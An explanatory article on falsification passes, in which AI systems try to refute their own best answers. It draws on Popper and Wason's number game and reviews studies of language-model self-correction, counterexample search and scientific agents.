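# Trying to disprove a leading answer before reporting it: how AI systems do it and whether it works

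## What it means to try to disprove a leading answer

A falsification pass is a step in which an AI system, or a procedure around it, tries to refute the system's best answer before anyone sees it or acts on it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers built such passes for language models that solve mathematics problems, operate other software on a user's behalf, test scientific hypotheses and look for flaws in code. The idea is much older and comes from the philosophy of science, chiefly from Karl Popper, who held that we should judge a theory by how well it survives serious attempts to refute it.

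Suppose a user asks an agent (a language model that can act through tools such as an inbox or a payment app) to split a dinner bill among the people who came. The agent looks up the amount, reads the guest list on the invitation and sends the payment requests. But one invitee had cancelled by message, and is now asked to pay for a dinner they did not eat. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that a wrong action can pass every check meant to confirm it. The amount was correct and the guest list was genuine, but the agent never looked for a reason why the people who came might differ from those invited.

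### The parts of a pass

The answer, explanation or action that a system currently favours, and would report if nothing intervened, is its leading hypothesis, or candidate. A pass that could have caught the dinner mistake has five parts:

1. A stated candidate. Here it might be: charge each of the eight people on the invitation one eighth of the bill, so that everyone who ate pays an equal share and nobody else pays.
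2. A list of specific ways in which the candidate could be wrong. Someone may have cancelled, or brought a friend, or already paid the restaurant in cash.
3. A test of each item on the list. The agent searches the messages from that week and looks through the payment history.
4. A verdict on each item. The evidence confirms the suspicion, dismisses it or leaves it open.
5. A rule for what happens next: report the candidate, revise it or withhold it.

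Testing is most reliable when it uses an external check, meaning a test whose result does not depend on the model's judgement. Examples include checking whether a cancellation message is in the inbox or whether a program crashes on a given input. Without such a check, the model has to weigh the objection by reasoning alone, and the verdict is only as good as that reasoning. Some systems can also abstain, returning "uncertain" on the candidate as a whole instead of accepting or rejecting it.

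The rule for what happens after an objection is raised determines how useful the verdicts are to the user. In the procedure of Oh and colleagues, an unresolved suspicion does not block an action, since some doubts can only be settled by carrying the action out. *CMASS* (2026), a suite of test questions for AI search agents, has a rule for confirmed objections. After a question and its answer pass the earlier checks, an independent "hunter" looks for rival answers, items wrongly included in a list or missing from it, conflicting values, and other ways to read the question. A verified refutation allows one attempt at repair, and a second refutation permanently excludes the question.

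### Popper's asymmetry

A single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. Popper generalized this in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, arguing that statements about single cases can contradict a universal statement but never establish it. The contradiction works by a deductive inference called *modus tollens*: if the theory is true, this observation cannot occur; it did occur; so the theory is false. In the lecture *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1957), Popper argued that confirmations are easy to find for nearly any theory if one looks for them, and that they should count only when they come from a test the theory could have failed. Einstein's prediction that starlight bends near the sun faced such a test during the eclipse of 1919. Popper contrasted this with the psychologist Alfred Adler, who in the same year readily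 explained the case of a child he had never seen and cited his "thousandfold experience" as the reason for his confidence.

The asymmetry between confirming and refuting doesn't fully apply to an answer to one particular question, because such an answer is seldom a universal law. For a dinner for eight, one could in principle settle the matter by confirming that each guest is coming. But the claim that *nothing* is wrong with the answer is universal, so the asymmetry does apply to it. One guest's cancellation refutes that claim, while many passed checks can still miss an error nobody thought of.

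Counterexamples can be mistaken too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper* explains that one genuine counter-instance is logically enough to refute a theory, but that in practice measurement error or a biased observer can produce a result that only seems to contradict it. Popper accepted that in practice a single conflicting result is never enough. Similar mistakes cause false rejections in falsification passes. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of economic theory done with the help of language models, describes a verifier that flagged mere differences of convention and called for generality that the result did not need. The project therefore treated each objection as a lead for a human to follow up.

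Popper asked scientists to set the criteria for refutation before they look, because a theory can be reconciled with almost any observation if its defenders may decide afterwards what would have counted against it. Oh and colleagues make the model commit to its suspicions before it gathers new evidence for the same reason. Popper also conceded that one can always rescue a theory by adding an assumption for the purpose or changing a definition. A model that keeps patching its answer until the objection no longer applies is doing something similar, and a limit on repairs, like the one in *CMASS*, at least stops the patching.

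In *Strong Inference*, the biophysicist John Platt (1964) urged scientists to routinely write down several alternative hypotheses, devise an experiment whose outcomes would exclude some of them, run it, and repeat with whatever remained. He thought people should ask "But sir, what experiment could disprove your hypothesis?" of their own ideas as much as of other people's. His insistence on alternatives adds something to Popper, since a rival answer is often the quickest way to see what to test for.

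### Procedures that look similar

A confirmation-oriented check tests whether the conditions that support an answer hold. In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) built one for agents. Before any action that changes something, a second agent checks that the action's inputs match what the software actually exposes, that it is clear which people or objects the action refers to, and that the action respects the task's constraints. It approves the action only if every check passes. This can catch real errors. In their example, a user asks for the items on an emailed checklist, and looking at the shopping cart prevents a wrong order because the cart already holds three unrelated things. Such a check is closer to a falsification pass than the names suggest, since both may read the same inbox or cart. But a falsification pass starts from how the action could fail, rather than from what must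 be true for it to go ahead, which makes it much easier to find a problem such as a guest who has cancelled.

General "improve your answer" prompting doesn't target a particular error. In *Self-Refine* (2023), an early example, one model writes a draft, then repeatedly comments on it and rewrites it until it meets a stopping condition. The comments may be unrelated to truth. In one example, the process makes a chat reply about table tennis more engaging. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) argues that a verifier that merely writes another fluent solution can replace a correct answer with a wrong one, so a check aimed at one candidate answer should leave it alone unless it finds a concrete inconsistency. The paper recommends logging whether the check found a mismatch and whether the final answer changed, so that someone can audit the check later.

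Self-consistency chooses an answer by vote. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 solutions to each problem from the same model and reported the most frequent final answer. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning tend to agree with one another more than incorrect ones do. The method doesn't check the most frequent answer for flaws, so an error that most of the samples share wins the vote. For example, if all 40 solutions split a dinner bill using the invitation list, they would all charge a guest who didn't come. In its basic form, the method also needs answers from a fixed set, such as numbers or multiple-choice options, so that they can be counted.

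In a debate, two or more model instances argue over an answer, and a judge or a vote decides. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge unaided. In the paper's example, two agents are asked where to go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until it reaches a statement that the human judge can assess. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Debate includes refutation, but it also gives each answer an advocate that argues to win, and the outcome depends on what persuades the judge. A falsification pass needs a test that the candidate answer can fail,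 but it doesn't need an advocate or a rival answer.

### What survival is worth

How much more should anyone trust an answer because it came through a pass? Three numbers settle this. Let p be the share of candidates that are right before the pass. The catch rate c is the share of wrong candidates that the pass rejects, and the false rejection rate f is the share of right candidates that it rejects. Out of all candidates, a fraction p(1 − f) are right and survive, and a fraction (1 − p)(1 − c) are wrong and survive. The chance that a surviving answer is right is therefore

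p(1 − f) / ( p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − c) )

Take 100 answers of which 70 are right, and send them through three different passes.

| Catch rate and false rejection rate | Right answers that survive | Wrong answers that survive | Share of survivors that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 50%, f = 10% | 63 | 15 | 81% |
| c = 2%, f = 0% | 70 | 29.4 | 70.4% |
| c = 30%, f = 30% | 49 | 21 | 70% |

A pass is informative only if it treats right and wrong answers differently. The pass that catches half of the errors raises reliability from 70% to 81%, but it also rejects seven right answers. The pass that catches 2% of errors does no harm, but its approval is almost no evidence that an answer is right, because it approves nearly everything. The pass that rejects 30% of right and wrong answers alike throws out 30 answers and would look rigorous to anyone watching, but the answers it keeps are exactly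 as reliable as unchecked ones.

Passing the check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by (1 − f)/(1 − c), which is 1.8, 1.02 and 1 for the three rows of the table. If f is larger than c, the factor is below 1, and answers that pass are less trustworthy than unchecked ones. This can happen in practice. On the action that ends a task, Oh and colleagues' version of the confirmation-oriented check rejected 4.1% of successful tasks and 1.8% of failed ones, while their refuting procedure rejected 2.9% of successful tasks and 20.7% of failed ones.

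The starting share of right answers, p, matters as much as the pass does. Suppose only 10 of 100 candidates are right, as may happen with speculative hypotheses. The same pass, which catches half the wrong answers and rejects a tenth of the right ones, now leaves 9 right answers among 54 survivors, or 17%. If 95 of 100 are right instead, 97% of the survivors are right, but the pass has rejected 9.5 right answers to remove 2.5 wrong ones, so about four in five of its rejections are mistakes. A user would therefore judge the pass much more harshly from its rejections alone than from its survivors alone.

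The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo drew a closely related idea from Popper. According to *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026), she holds that passing a test makes a claim more credible only if the test would very probably have exposed a flaw if the claim had one. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) gives her definition of a severe test, in which the hypothesis must agree with the data and must also be very likely to fail the test if it is false. The second condition in effect requires a high catch rate, which rules out the pass that catches 2% of errors. The formula above requires more than a high catch rate, however. A pass that rejected 95% of all answers regardless of merit would also reject 95% of the wrong ones, but surviving it would be no evidence that an answer was right.

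In practice, nobody knows c for the specific error that matters in a given case. *Theorist Toolbox* notes that when its verifier fails to break a claim, this shows only that the attempts it made failed. Two passes, each multiplying the odds by 1.8, would raise 70% to about 88% if their misses were independent. But the second pass is as likely as the first to miss a flawed lemma that both the proposer and the verifier accept, or a numerical check run on only one random seed.

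The formula covers answers that survive. Depending on its rule at the end of the pass, a system may withhold the rest or revise them. If the system in the first row of the table withholds its 22 rejected answers, it reports 78 answers, 63 of them right. If it revises them, at least 7 of the 22 replacements, or 32%, must be right to get back to the original 70. According to *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), accuracy after revision equals the old accuracy times the share of right answers that the model keeps, plus the old error rate times the share of wrong answers that it fixes. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4 Turbo began at 93.6% accuracy. It kept 96.8% of its right answers and fixed 23.9% of its wrong ones, but its accuracy still fell to 92.1% because it had so many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix.

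Telling a model to be more critical raises the share of wrong answers it fixes but lowers the share of right answers it keeps. When the researchers told the small model Llama3-8B to look for errors, instead of just asking it the question again, it fixed 19.4 percentage points more of its wrong answers and kept 23.1 points fewer of its right ones, on average across three benchmarks. More rounds of correction do not remove this trade-off. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the two shares stay constant from round to round, accuracy converges to a limit that does not depend on the starting accuracy. The limit is r / (1 − k + r), where r is the share of wrong answers fixed and k is the share of right answers kept. On the school mathematics problems, where Llama3-8B started at 71%, its figures give a limit of about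 84% when it is just asked the question again and about 68% when it is told to find errors.

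## Whether people and models look for disconfirming evidence

A separate falsification pass would add little if people and language models already tried to refute their own answers. Since 1960, psychologists have studied whether people do this, often with a number game, and *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a version of that game. Both people and models mostly try examples that fit what they already believe. Whether this is a mistake depends on the problem, though psychologists took nearly three decades to spell that out.

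### Wason's number game

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to discover it. The rule was that the numbers increase. The students wrote down their own triples, with a reason for each, and Wason told them after each one whether it fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. Students who announced a wrong rule carried on until they found the right one, gave up or ran past 45 minutes.

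One 19-year-old student played as follows.

| Triples she tried | Did they fit? | Rule she then announced |
|---|---|---|
| 8 10 12, 14 16 18, 20 22 24, 1 3 5 | Yes, all four | Start with any number and add two each time (wrong) |
| 2 6 10, 1 50 99 | Yes, both | The middle number is the average of the other two (wrong) |
| 3 10 17, 0 3 6 | Yes, both | The gaps between neighbouring numbers are equal (wrong) |
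| 12 8 4 | No | Add the same number each time (wrong) |
| 1 4 9 | Yes | Any three numbers in order of size (right) |

It took her 17 minutes. Her first four triples all fitted "add two each time", and no triple that fits this rule could have refuted it, because the true rule only required the numbers to go up. She could have refuted her rule at once with 2, 4, 7, which breaks it but gets a "yes". Trying 6, 4, 2 would not have helped, because it breaks both rules and she would have heard the "no" she expected. Her breakthrough was 1, 4, 9, the first triple she tried with unequal gaps.

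Six students announced the right rule the first time, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced anything. Ten more found the rule on their second announcement, and 21 of the 29 had found it by the end, according to Jhaveri and colleagues. To measure how the students had been testing, Wason compared each stated reason with the triple it was given for and with all later ones, then divided the number of mismatches by the number of matches. Up to the first announcement, this ratio averaged 1.79 for the six who were right and 0.24 for the 22 who were wrong. Fifteen of the 22 had tried no triples that conflicted with their reasons. Those who were wrong had also tried an average of only 3.7 triples before announcing, compared with 8 for those who were right.

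Students did not always abandon a rule after Wason told them it was wrong. In 16 of 31 cases, the next triple a student tried still fitted the rule he had just rejected. Three students announced the same rule again in different words, apparently believing it was a new one. Wason compared this to magical thinking, in which people blame a failed spell on its pronunciation. But he also thought that many of the first mistakes may have happened because students knew number-series puzzles with only one correct continuation, and assumed that only one rule could fit 2, 4, 6.

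### When a test that fits the guess can refute it

Wason's ratio counts a triple that doesn't fit the player's guess as an attempt to refute the guess, and a triple that fits as an attempt to confirm it. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, objected that this confuses trying a case that should fail if the guess is right with trying the case most likely to prove the guess wrong. The two are the same in Wason's game only because the obvious guesses are narrower than the true rule.

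Suppose a player guesses "increases by two". What could refute the guess depends on the rule the experimenter has in mind.

| True rule | Can a triple that fits the guess refute it? | Can a triple that breaks the guess refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers (wider than the guess) | No | Yes: 2 4 7 gets a yes |
| Three even numbers (overlaps the guess) | Yes: 1 3 5 gets a no | Yes: 4 6 2 gets a yes |
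| Consecutive even numbers (narrower than the guess) | Yes: 1 3 5 gets a no | No |
| Increases by two (same as the guess) | No | No |

In a fifth case, the guess and the true rule share no examples, so any test that fits the guess refutes it. That can't happen here, because players start with one triple that fits both. The 19-year-old student ran into the overlapping case without noticing. She had just announced that the gaps were equal, and 12, 8, 4 has equal gaps, so the "no" refuted her rule.

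Players do not know which row of the table they are in, but Klayman and Ha showed that they can often estimate which kind of test is more promising. Let t be the share of all cases that fit the true rule, and h the share that fit the guess. Let a be the chance that a case fitting the guess turns out not to fit the true rule, and b the chance that a case breaking the guess turns out to fit it after all. Then a and b are the chances of refutation from the two kinds of test. Every case that fits the true rule lies either inside the guess or outside it, so

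t = h(1 − a) + (1 − h)b

If the guess covers about as many cases as the true rule, h equals t, and the equation simplifies to a/b = (1 − t)/t. When one case in ten has the property, a test expected to succeed is nine times as likely to refute the guess as a test expected to fail. For example, researchers checking a theory about who gets a rare disease can find healthy people in the supposed risk group much more easily than patients outside it.

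Testing cases that are expected to succeed, which Klayman and Ha call the positive test strategy, is therefore a sensible default for rare properties. It would even work for Wason's rule if people's guesses covered as many triples as the rule does. About one in six triples drawn from a large range is increasing, which gives a ratio of five to one in favour of positive tests. But "add two each time" covers only a tiny fraction of triples, all of them increasing, so no triple that fits the guess can disprove it. Positive tests fail here because the starting example suggests a rule much narrower than the true one.

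The objection applies directly to falsification passes. The agent splitting the dinner bill runs a positive test when it checks whether each person on the invitation came. This test can find the guest who cancelled but would miss a friend whom somebody brought along. To find that friend, the agent has to look at people it did not plan to charge, and that check would miss the guest who cancelled.

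The ratio of incompatible to compatible tests is only a rough measure of how hard somebody is trying to be proved wrong. Klayman and Ha cite a 1980 experiment in which Tweney and colleagues kept Wason's rule but replaced "fits" and "does not fit" with two neutral labels, DAX and MED. Players succeeded much more often, although they tried even fewer triples that they expected not to be DAX and so would have looked more biased by Wason's measure. They treated DAX and MED as two separate rules and tried examples of each.

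### Language models play the game

For their version of the game, Jhaveri and colleagues wrote a larger set of rules, such as "all prime numbers", "descending" and "at least one odd". They put the rules in groups of four and chose starting triples that satisfied all four rules in a group, so that these could not reveal which rule was hidden. The test set had four groups, with five starting triples per group and four possible hidden rules per triple, for a total of 80 episodes. In each turn of an episode, the model gives its guess, proposes a triple and receives feedback on whether the triple fits the hidden rule. An episode lasts up to 45 turns.

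Unlike Wason's students, the model is never told whether a guess was right. An episode counts as solved if the right rule appears among the guesses at any point, so a model can succeed without ever settling on the answer. A second model judged whether each guess meant the same as the hidden rule, and its judgments matched a human check in 198 of 200 cases. To calculate the ratio, the researchers had a model turn each guess into a short program and ran the program on the triple that followed. This method differs slightly from Wason's because it compares each test with the current guess, while he compared it with all the reasons given so far.

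The study tested eight models but counts them as eleven, because it ran three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 both with and without thinking. A model in thinking mode writes out a long chain of reasoning before it replies. Under ordinary instructions, success rates ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 without thinking to 73% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All eleven had ratios below 1, from 0.14 to 0.72, which means that each proposed more triples that fitted its guess than triples that broke it.

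The researchers then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. Under Think-in-Opposites, the player picks a feature of the example, such as the numbers being even, and tests a triple with the opposite feature. If the new triple still fits the rule, the feature probably doesn't matter. Under Dual-Goal, which uses the labels from the 1980 experiment, the player looks for two rules, one for DAX triples and one for MED triples. The averages below give each model equal weight.

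| | Ordinary instructions | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, six thinking models | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Success, five non-thinking models | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| Ratio, six thinking models | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Ratio, five non-thinking models | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The paper's summary reports that average success rose from 42% to 56%, but this covers only the thinking models and averages the two interventions together. Across all eleven models, the same calculation gives a rise from 32% to 39%. Think-in-Opposites raised success in ten of the eleven and made no difference in the smallest non-thinking model. Dual-Goal raised success in all six thinking models but lowered it in three of the five non-thinking models.

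The non-thinking version of Qwen3-32B had the largest drop under Dual-Goal, from 33% to 10%. Having to state two rules at once seems to have made its guesses worse from the start, and the drop probably had little to do with how it tested them. Under ordinary instructions, its opening guess, made before any test, was right in 18 of the 80 episodes. Under Dual-Goal, the opening guess was right in only 8, and the model solved no more episodes after that.

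Some comparisons fit badly with the idea that thinking models improve because they try harder to refute themselves, although success and the ratio do rise together across models and instructions, both with and without thinking. Turning thinking on raised the success of all three Qwen3 models under ordinary instructions while their ratios fell, in the largest from 0.50 to 0.14. QwQ-32B, another thinking model, went from 50% to 59% success under Think-in-Opposites with almost no change in its ratio, and to 58% under Dual-Goal with a ratio more than twice as high.

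Klayman and Ha identified part of the problem. One starting triple in the test set is 97, 67, 37, and one of its possible hidden rules is "all prime numbers". If a model guesses "all positive", only a triple that fits the guess, such as 4, 6, 8, can refute it. Under the ratio, that triple would count as a sign of confirmation bias.

A model also has to learn from the answers it gets. GPT-4o, which has no thinking mode, solved 9 of the 80 episodes under ordinary instructions, all with its first guess. In each of the other 71, it received 45 answers and never found the right rule. About one in five of the triples it tested did not fit its current guess, so some of those answers could in principle have helped.

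Longer reasoning may also explain some of the gains, since most of the thinking models wrote more per turn under the interventions. It can't explain all of them, because Qwen3-14B went from 34% to 58% under Dual-Goal while writing about 1% more, and QwQ-32B improved under Think-in-Opposites while writing less. The advice to change one feature and see whether the answer changes may itself help, regardless of how it affects the balance of fitting and breaking triples.

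### Training the habit into a model

Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to make the behaviour permanent, so that it wouldn't depend on someone including the instruction. They recorded a model's test turns as it played under Think-in-Opposites, then fine-tuned a model (trained it further) to produce the same turns under the ordinary instructions. The training set contained 72,000 test turns from 1,600 games, whose rules differed from those in the test.

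Qwen3-32B rose from 41% to 64% after training on its own recorded turns, about what it had reached with the instruction. Qwen3-8B rose from 21% to 59% after training on the larger model's Think-in-Opposites games. A good part of that gain came from having a stronger teacher, because training on the larger model's ordinary games raised it to 44%.

The researchers used the Blicket test to see whether the habit carried over to a different problem. Developmental psychologists designed the test to study how children reason about causes. Some of the objects in a room, called "blickets", switch on a machine. The player places objects on the machine, sees whether it turns on, and has to work out which objects are blickets and how they combine. The 192 episodes used four or eight objects and three kinds of rule: any blicket is enough, all of them are needed, or exactly one must be present.

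The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B solved 77% of these episodes, up from 57% before training, although its training had not included them. Its ratio rose from 0.54 to 0.88. The small model showed no clear transfer. It solved 32% before training, 34% after training on its own games and 38% after training on the large model's games, and neither gain was statistically significant. Giving the large model the Think-in-Opposites instruction on the new task worked better than the training, with 86% of episodes solved.

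### Finding the input that breaks a program

In the number game, people can quickly make up a triple that breaks their guess, but real errors are harder to expose. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured this difficulty in *Can Language Models Falsify?* using REFUTE, a collection of 324 wrong programs that people had submitted to online programming contests. A model receives the problem and a wrong program, and must write code that produces a valid input on which the program gives the wrong output. The researchers then apply an external check by running the wrong program and a correct one on that input and comparing the results.

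OpenAI's o3-mini, the strongest model tested, could often solve a programming problem without being able to show why someone else's solution was wrong. It found a counterexample for just under 9% of the incorrect programs, although its contest rating implied that it could solve about 48% of the problems from scratch. Letting models run code up to ten times made no consistent difference, and o3-mini reached only 9.3% even with a correct program to compare against.

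The choice of programs somewhat exaggerates the contrast. Sinha and colleagues gave priority to submissions that had passed all the official tests before another contestant found an input that broke them, and removed any that failed on randomly generated inputs. Ordinary checking had therefore already missed these errors. The 48% is also an estimate from ratings, not a measurement of o3-mini solving the problems in this experiment.

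Newer models do much better on a related task. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave models wrong programs that had passed a weaker set of tests but failed the official ones. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.8% of them with thinking and 23.8% without it, and GPT-5-Mini broke 51.4%. Their system can run the program under attack, calculate worst cases in Python, generate very large inputs and revise a failed attempt. For GPT-5-Mini, removing the ability to revise lowered the success rate by 4.8 percentage points, and removing any other single component lowered it by less than two.

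The two sets of results are hard to compare. REFUTE excluded programs that were only too slow or used too much memory, whereas Shi and colleagues counted those failures. Easier targets probably explain some of the difference, since the older DeepSeek-V3, which also works without thinking, broke fewer than 4% of the programs in REFUTE. No model was tested on both sets of programs, so we don't know how much of the difference comes from better models.

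Because all the programs are wrong, these scores are catch rates. A correct program can't be rejected in this setting, since a counterexample counts only if a known correct solution handles the input properly. If a program survives an attack with a 9% catch rate, the odds that it is right therefore rise by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.09), or about 1.1. With a 64.8% catch rate, the factor is about 2.8. Someone checking a new program without a known correct solution would do worse, because they would also have to work out the right output and could get it wrong.

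### What agents do with the evidence

A refutation is of no use if the system ignores it. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied this in more than 25,000 runs of AI agents working on scientific tasks in eight domains. Some tasks, such as running a molecular simulation, mainly require the agent to carry out a known procedure correctly. Others require it to find something out, such as which metal ions are in a solution. For that task, the agent has a limited sample, which it tests by adding reagents, heating it and watching what changes colour or settles out.

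The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step in a sample of the runs, for example as stating a hypothesis, testing it, gathering evidence or updating a belief, and mark how the steps depended on one another. On 25 runs that people also labelled, it agreed with them 95.7% of the time. In 68% of the sampled runs, the agent at some point gathered evidence and went on without using it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. The agent never updated a belief in 71% of runs, and it revised one because of a refutation in 26%. It ran several independent tests of the same hypothesis in only 7%.

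The 26% is a share of all sampled runs, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent, so it doesn't mean that agents ignore refutations three times out of four. An agent running a simulation with a prescribed procedure may have no belief to revise, and agents scored close to perfect on some of these tasks. The results on harder tasks are more worrying. When agents had to form and test hypotheses, they left some evidence unused in 60% of runs, and untested hypotheses appeared in 63%, a higher rate than across all runs. Even the best combination of model and software scored below 60% on the broadest versions of the ion task and of a task about working out molecular structures.

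Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better software around the model cannot fix this alone. In their statistical model of success, the underlying model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation, and the choice of software for 1.5%. But they compared only two general-purpose designs, which differed in how the agent expressed its actions. Neither included an instruction to look for evidence against the agent's hypothesis, which helped the thinking models in the number game. The researchers also gave agents the opening steps of earlier successful runs. On the hardest tasks, this helped only once the agent had received nearly the whole solution.

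The three models tested, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all date from 2025 or earlier, but the similarity between them is still informative. The stronger models stated more hypotheses and gathered more evidence than the weaker ones, yet linked evidence to hypotheses in much the same way.

### Procedures that make people consider the opposite

Asking people to be fair does little to correct one-sided testing. In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty studies with conflicting findings on whether it deters murder. People in this situation tend to find fault with whichever study contradicts them. The researchers asked some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to consider at each step whether they would have judged the same study the same way if its results had gone the other way.

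The specific question reduced the bias more than the appeal to fairness did. A second experiment, on how people choose questions to test an impression of someone's personality, gave the same result. Like Think-in-Opposites, the successful instruction tells people what to imagine. It also doesn't require a second person to play devil's advocate.

Intelligence agencies have tried to turn the search for disconfirming evidence into a routine. Richards Heuer, who had worked for the CIA, set out a method called the analysis of competing hypotheses in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst lists all the reasonable explanations as the columns of a table and the evidence as its rows, then works along each row, asking whether that piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well doesn't help the analyst choose between them.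 The analyst then tries to reject explanations and provisionally keeps the one with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence in its favour.

Controlled trials of the method have been disappointing. Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, found that it reduced bias only among participants with no professional experience of analysis. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to work with or without the method. The analysts trained in it did not follow all of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate.

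*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared the probabilities analysts gave with the correct ones. Analysts who used the method were better at telling which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of analysts who did not use it. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts, the mean error fell by 61%.

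## Second looks at mathematical answers

Second looks are easy to study in mathematics because a program can compare each final answer with the known one and count how many mistakes a model repairs and how many right answers it spoils. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again without outside information. On a sample of 200 school word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. Earlier studies had reported gains, but some of them had used the known answers to decide when to stop revising. Accuracy cannot fall if a model revises only wrong answers, and nobody has the known answers outside a test. The likely bottleneck is finding errors rather than correcting them, which is the conclusion in the title of another 2023 paper, *LLMs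 cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*.

### Newer models

Some newer models gain a lot from an unaided second look, and others still lose. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tried it with 28 models on the full set of 1,319 school problems from which Huang and colleagues had drawn their sample. Accuracy fell in 10 of the 28. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, for example, got 1,220 problems right at first. It then repaired 27 of its 99 mistakes, which is a respectable 27%, and spoiled 31 right answers, which is only 2.5% of them, and ended up four answers worse off. (About half of its first attempts had run into a length limit, so it might do better with more room.)

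OLMo-3-7B had the opposite problem. The procedure asked the model whether to keep or change each answer, and kept the answer if the model gave no clear verdict. It kept all 1,301 answers that went through this step. Of these, 533 were right, so the check missed all 768 wrong answers.

Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 17.4% to 43.0% after a second look. It corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed 19% of its right ones to wrong ones. A model with the same two rates would lose accuracy if it started above about 65%. Part of the gain probably also comes from a low starting score. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, Llama3-8B, a slightly older model of the same size, started at 71% on school mathematics. Huang and colleagues had already warned that gains attributed to a second look can come from instructions that belonged in the first prompt. On a writing task where revision had seemed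 to help, a clearer first prompt raised the initial score to 81.8%, and revising those answers lowered it to 75.1%.

It helps a great deal if the model can easily check its answer. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five newer models logic puzzles in which the solver sets each variable to true or false to make a long formula true. Finding a solution can be very hard, but anyone can check one by plugging in the values. All five models improved, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 76% to 94%, and none changed a right answer to a wrong one in more than 2.1% of the puzzles.

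On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test across many subjects, Haiku's accuracy rose from 11% on its first answers to 13.5% on its second, which was not a statistically significant change. It kept 23% of its right answers and corrected 12% of its wrong ones, so it was answering nearly afresh.

### What reasoning models do after their first answer

Reasoning models, like the thinking models that played the number game, take second looks without being asked. After reaching an answer, they often keep working and state the same answer or a different one several more times. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what this extra work achieves. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five problem sets, ranging from fairly easy competition questions to the AIME, a hard American contest for school students.

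To isolate the second looks, the researchers had another model read each solution line by line and mark every line that stated an answer to the question, even a provisional one. They counted everything up to the first marked line as solving the problem and everything after it as reflection. A program then compared each marked answer with the known one. People reviewed 426 of the marked answers and agreed with 94% of them.

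More than 90% of the second looks left the answer unchanged. For most models, under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The second looks used between 16.8% and 47.8% of all tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

Even a perfect checker would mostly confirm its earlier answers, so the 90% figure does not by itself show that checking fails. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right at the first attempt, then restates its answer four more times in each solution. A perfect checker would correct all 20 mistakes at the first opportunity, so only 20 of its 400 second looks, or 5%, would turn a wrong answer right. The "under 2%" figure should therefore be compared with roughly 5%, not 100%.

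Comparing the accuracy of the first and final answers gives a fairer measure. The gain in accuracy, divided by the share of first answers that were wrong, is the share of mistakes repaired, net of right answers that the model spoiled. Averaged over the five problem sets, this share ranged from 7% to 19% across models. It varied much more between problem sets.

| Problem set | First answers that were right | Wrong first answers repaired (net) |
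|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 53% to 90% | −3% to 9% |
| AIME 2025 | 33% to 86% | 2% to 10% |
| AMC | 76% to 96% | −29% to 18% |
| Olympiad Bench | 59% to 78% | 12% to 28% |
| Math500 | 84% to 95% | 29% to 67% |

Second looks worked best on Math500, the easiest set, and hardly helped on the hard AIME problems. (The AMC range is wide because some models made few mistakes there, so a handful of spoiled answers changes the figure a lot.) Most of the models also took more second looks on Math500 than on the AIME. However, some of the apparent repairs on Math500 may be marking errors. Only 5% to 16% of first answers there were wrong, so if the marking model counted an intermediate result as an answer in a few percent of solutions, that would account for a good part of the apparent repairs.

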